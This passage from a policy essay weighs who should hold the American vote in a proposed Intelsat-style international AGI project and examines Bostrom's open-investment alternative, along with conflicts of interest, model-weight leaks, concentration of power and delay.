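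An instruction to stop would be the hardest for a seat holder to obey. The project is supposed to slow down if its models become dangerous, perhaps for months, while other countries wait for the benefits. A government department holding the seat would lose some prestige, and a laboratory would lose some work. A company would have to tell its shareholders that its main asset would earn nothing for the time being, so its directors would have a strong incentive to argue that the danger was exaggerated. Comsat, which held the American seat in Intelsat, faced less of this conflict because the government usually wanted more service.

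All three would have conflicts of interest over the choice of contractor. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports pledges of $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Forethought names the same companies as possible contractors, so the Energy Department would be choosing among its donors. A laboratory would want the American data centres on its site. The company's conflict could be worse, because if Congress reserved half its shares for AI companies, as it reserved half of Comsat's for the carriers, the bidders would own part of the organisation that cast the American vote.

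A government department is the best choice to hold the country's vote, mainly because it can accept a pause and commit the government. It could also start at once, whereas Comsat did not sell its shares until nearly two years after Congress passed the Act authorizing the company. A laboratory could host the computers, guard the American part of the weights and advise on tests. Private investors could supply some of the money through a company that has no vote.

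The government would still have to choose which department held the seat. Energy has the laboratories, Commerce has the testing centre, and the State Department would expect to manage relations with the other founders. If the statute did not specify which of them prevailed, they would probably repeat the old argument between the State Department and the FCC.

### Shares instead of seats

Bostrom would leave AGI with companies, without national seats. In his model, companies follow safety rules set by the host government and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. Some classes of shares could carry more votes than others, and those with the most votes might go only to countries that accept a common set of rules. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country.

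A government could vote through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The government could instruct the fund, as it could a designated entity, but the fund could sell its shares and leave at any time.

Bostrom argues that opening the project to foreign investors would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, because the companies and the law already exist. Private investors could pay most of the cost, and rich and powerful people abroad who invested would have a reason to protect the project. He also trusts property law more than international promises. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 to cooperate on atomic energy, and later agreed to continue cooperating after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together. Congress can override even a formal treaty with a later statute, but the Constitution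 requires it to pay for property it takes.

This is a good argument about money but a weaker one about control. One of Bostrom's own examples of a broken treaty is the American seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. A foreign government whose shares the United States had seized might also receive compensation, but it would lose its say in how Americans used AGI.

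Intelsat's history after it became a company in 2001 is another reason for doubt, because the governments that licensed it had much more control than the other former members. An AGI company in the United States would put the US government in the same position. Bostrom accepts that the host could restrict exports of the best AI, and that a rival such as China might still build its own. He also concedes that a project between governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might pay less American tax on their profits from it.

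Critics doubt that any government could credibly promise never to nationalise such a company. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds is a sign that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But repaying a bond is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the most powerful technology in the world in private hands.

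Wei Dai, who says he declined to invest early in Anthropic because of the danger from AI, objects that Bostrom's model would give founders and early investors an enormous reward for increasing that danger. Bostrom replied that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. Forethought's project would have a milder version of this problem, because it would pay the same companies for contract work.

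### Leaks, power and delay

Each new member adds people who might steal or lose the technology. Forethought counts this as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with a purely American one. It proposes keeping the founding group small, giving each founder only part of the weights, and letting other countries use the models without holding the weights. Members would also have less reason to develop their own AGI.

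These measures would help, although four of the nine founders are outside the existing intelligence alliance. The project also could not give members free access to all its inventions and technical data, as Intelsat did. A governor needs test results and plans to vote, but not the model weights. The worst leak from Urenco's centrifuge programme came through a subcontractor's employee, so the AI companies' staff would probably need closer monitoring than the board.

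A project that kept its secrets would be a monopoly. Forethought accepts that this could lead to more abuse of power than well-regulated private companies would, but hopes that a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, since each member would fear the others and insist on checks. The author has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing the note, partly because commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI that does what people want.

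The checks would also have to work inside the United States. A fully obedient representative would be dangerous here, although governments normally want obedience. The United States could settle ordinary business with its own 52 per cent, so a department that followed every instruction would give the President direct control of that business. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring written instructions, with copies to its own committees, and by forbidding certain instructions. The draft treaty already suggests that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person, and American law could forbid the representative to vote for an AI that is.

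A more practical objection is delay. Intelsat took two years to set up, which was quick for an international organisation but could be too long if AGI is near. Talks might also take longer now because the allies have more to bargain with. For example, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought again proposes starting with a small group and an interim agreement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

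Postponing the permanent terms would be riskier for the allies than it was in 1964 because, as Forethought acknowledges, the American lead might grow this time instead of shrinking. Five years after AGI arrived, the United States might no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese materials. The other founders would therefore need to get the founder count and the shutdown switches into the interim agreement, while the Americans still had a reason to grant them.
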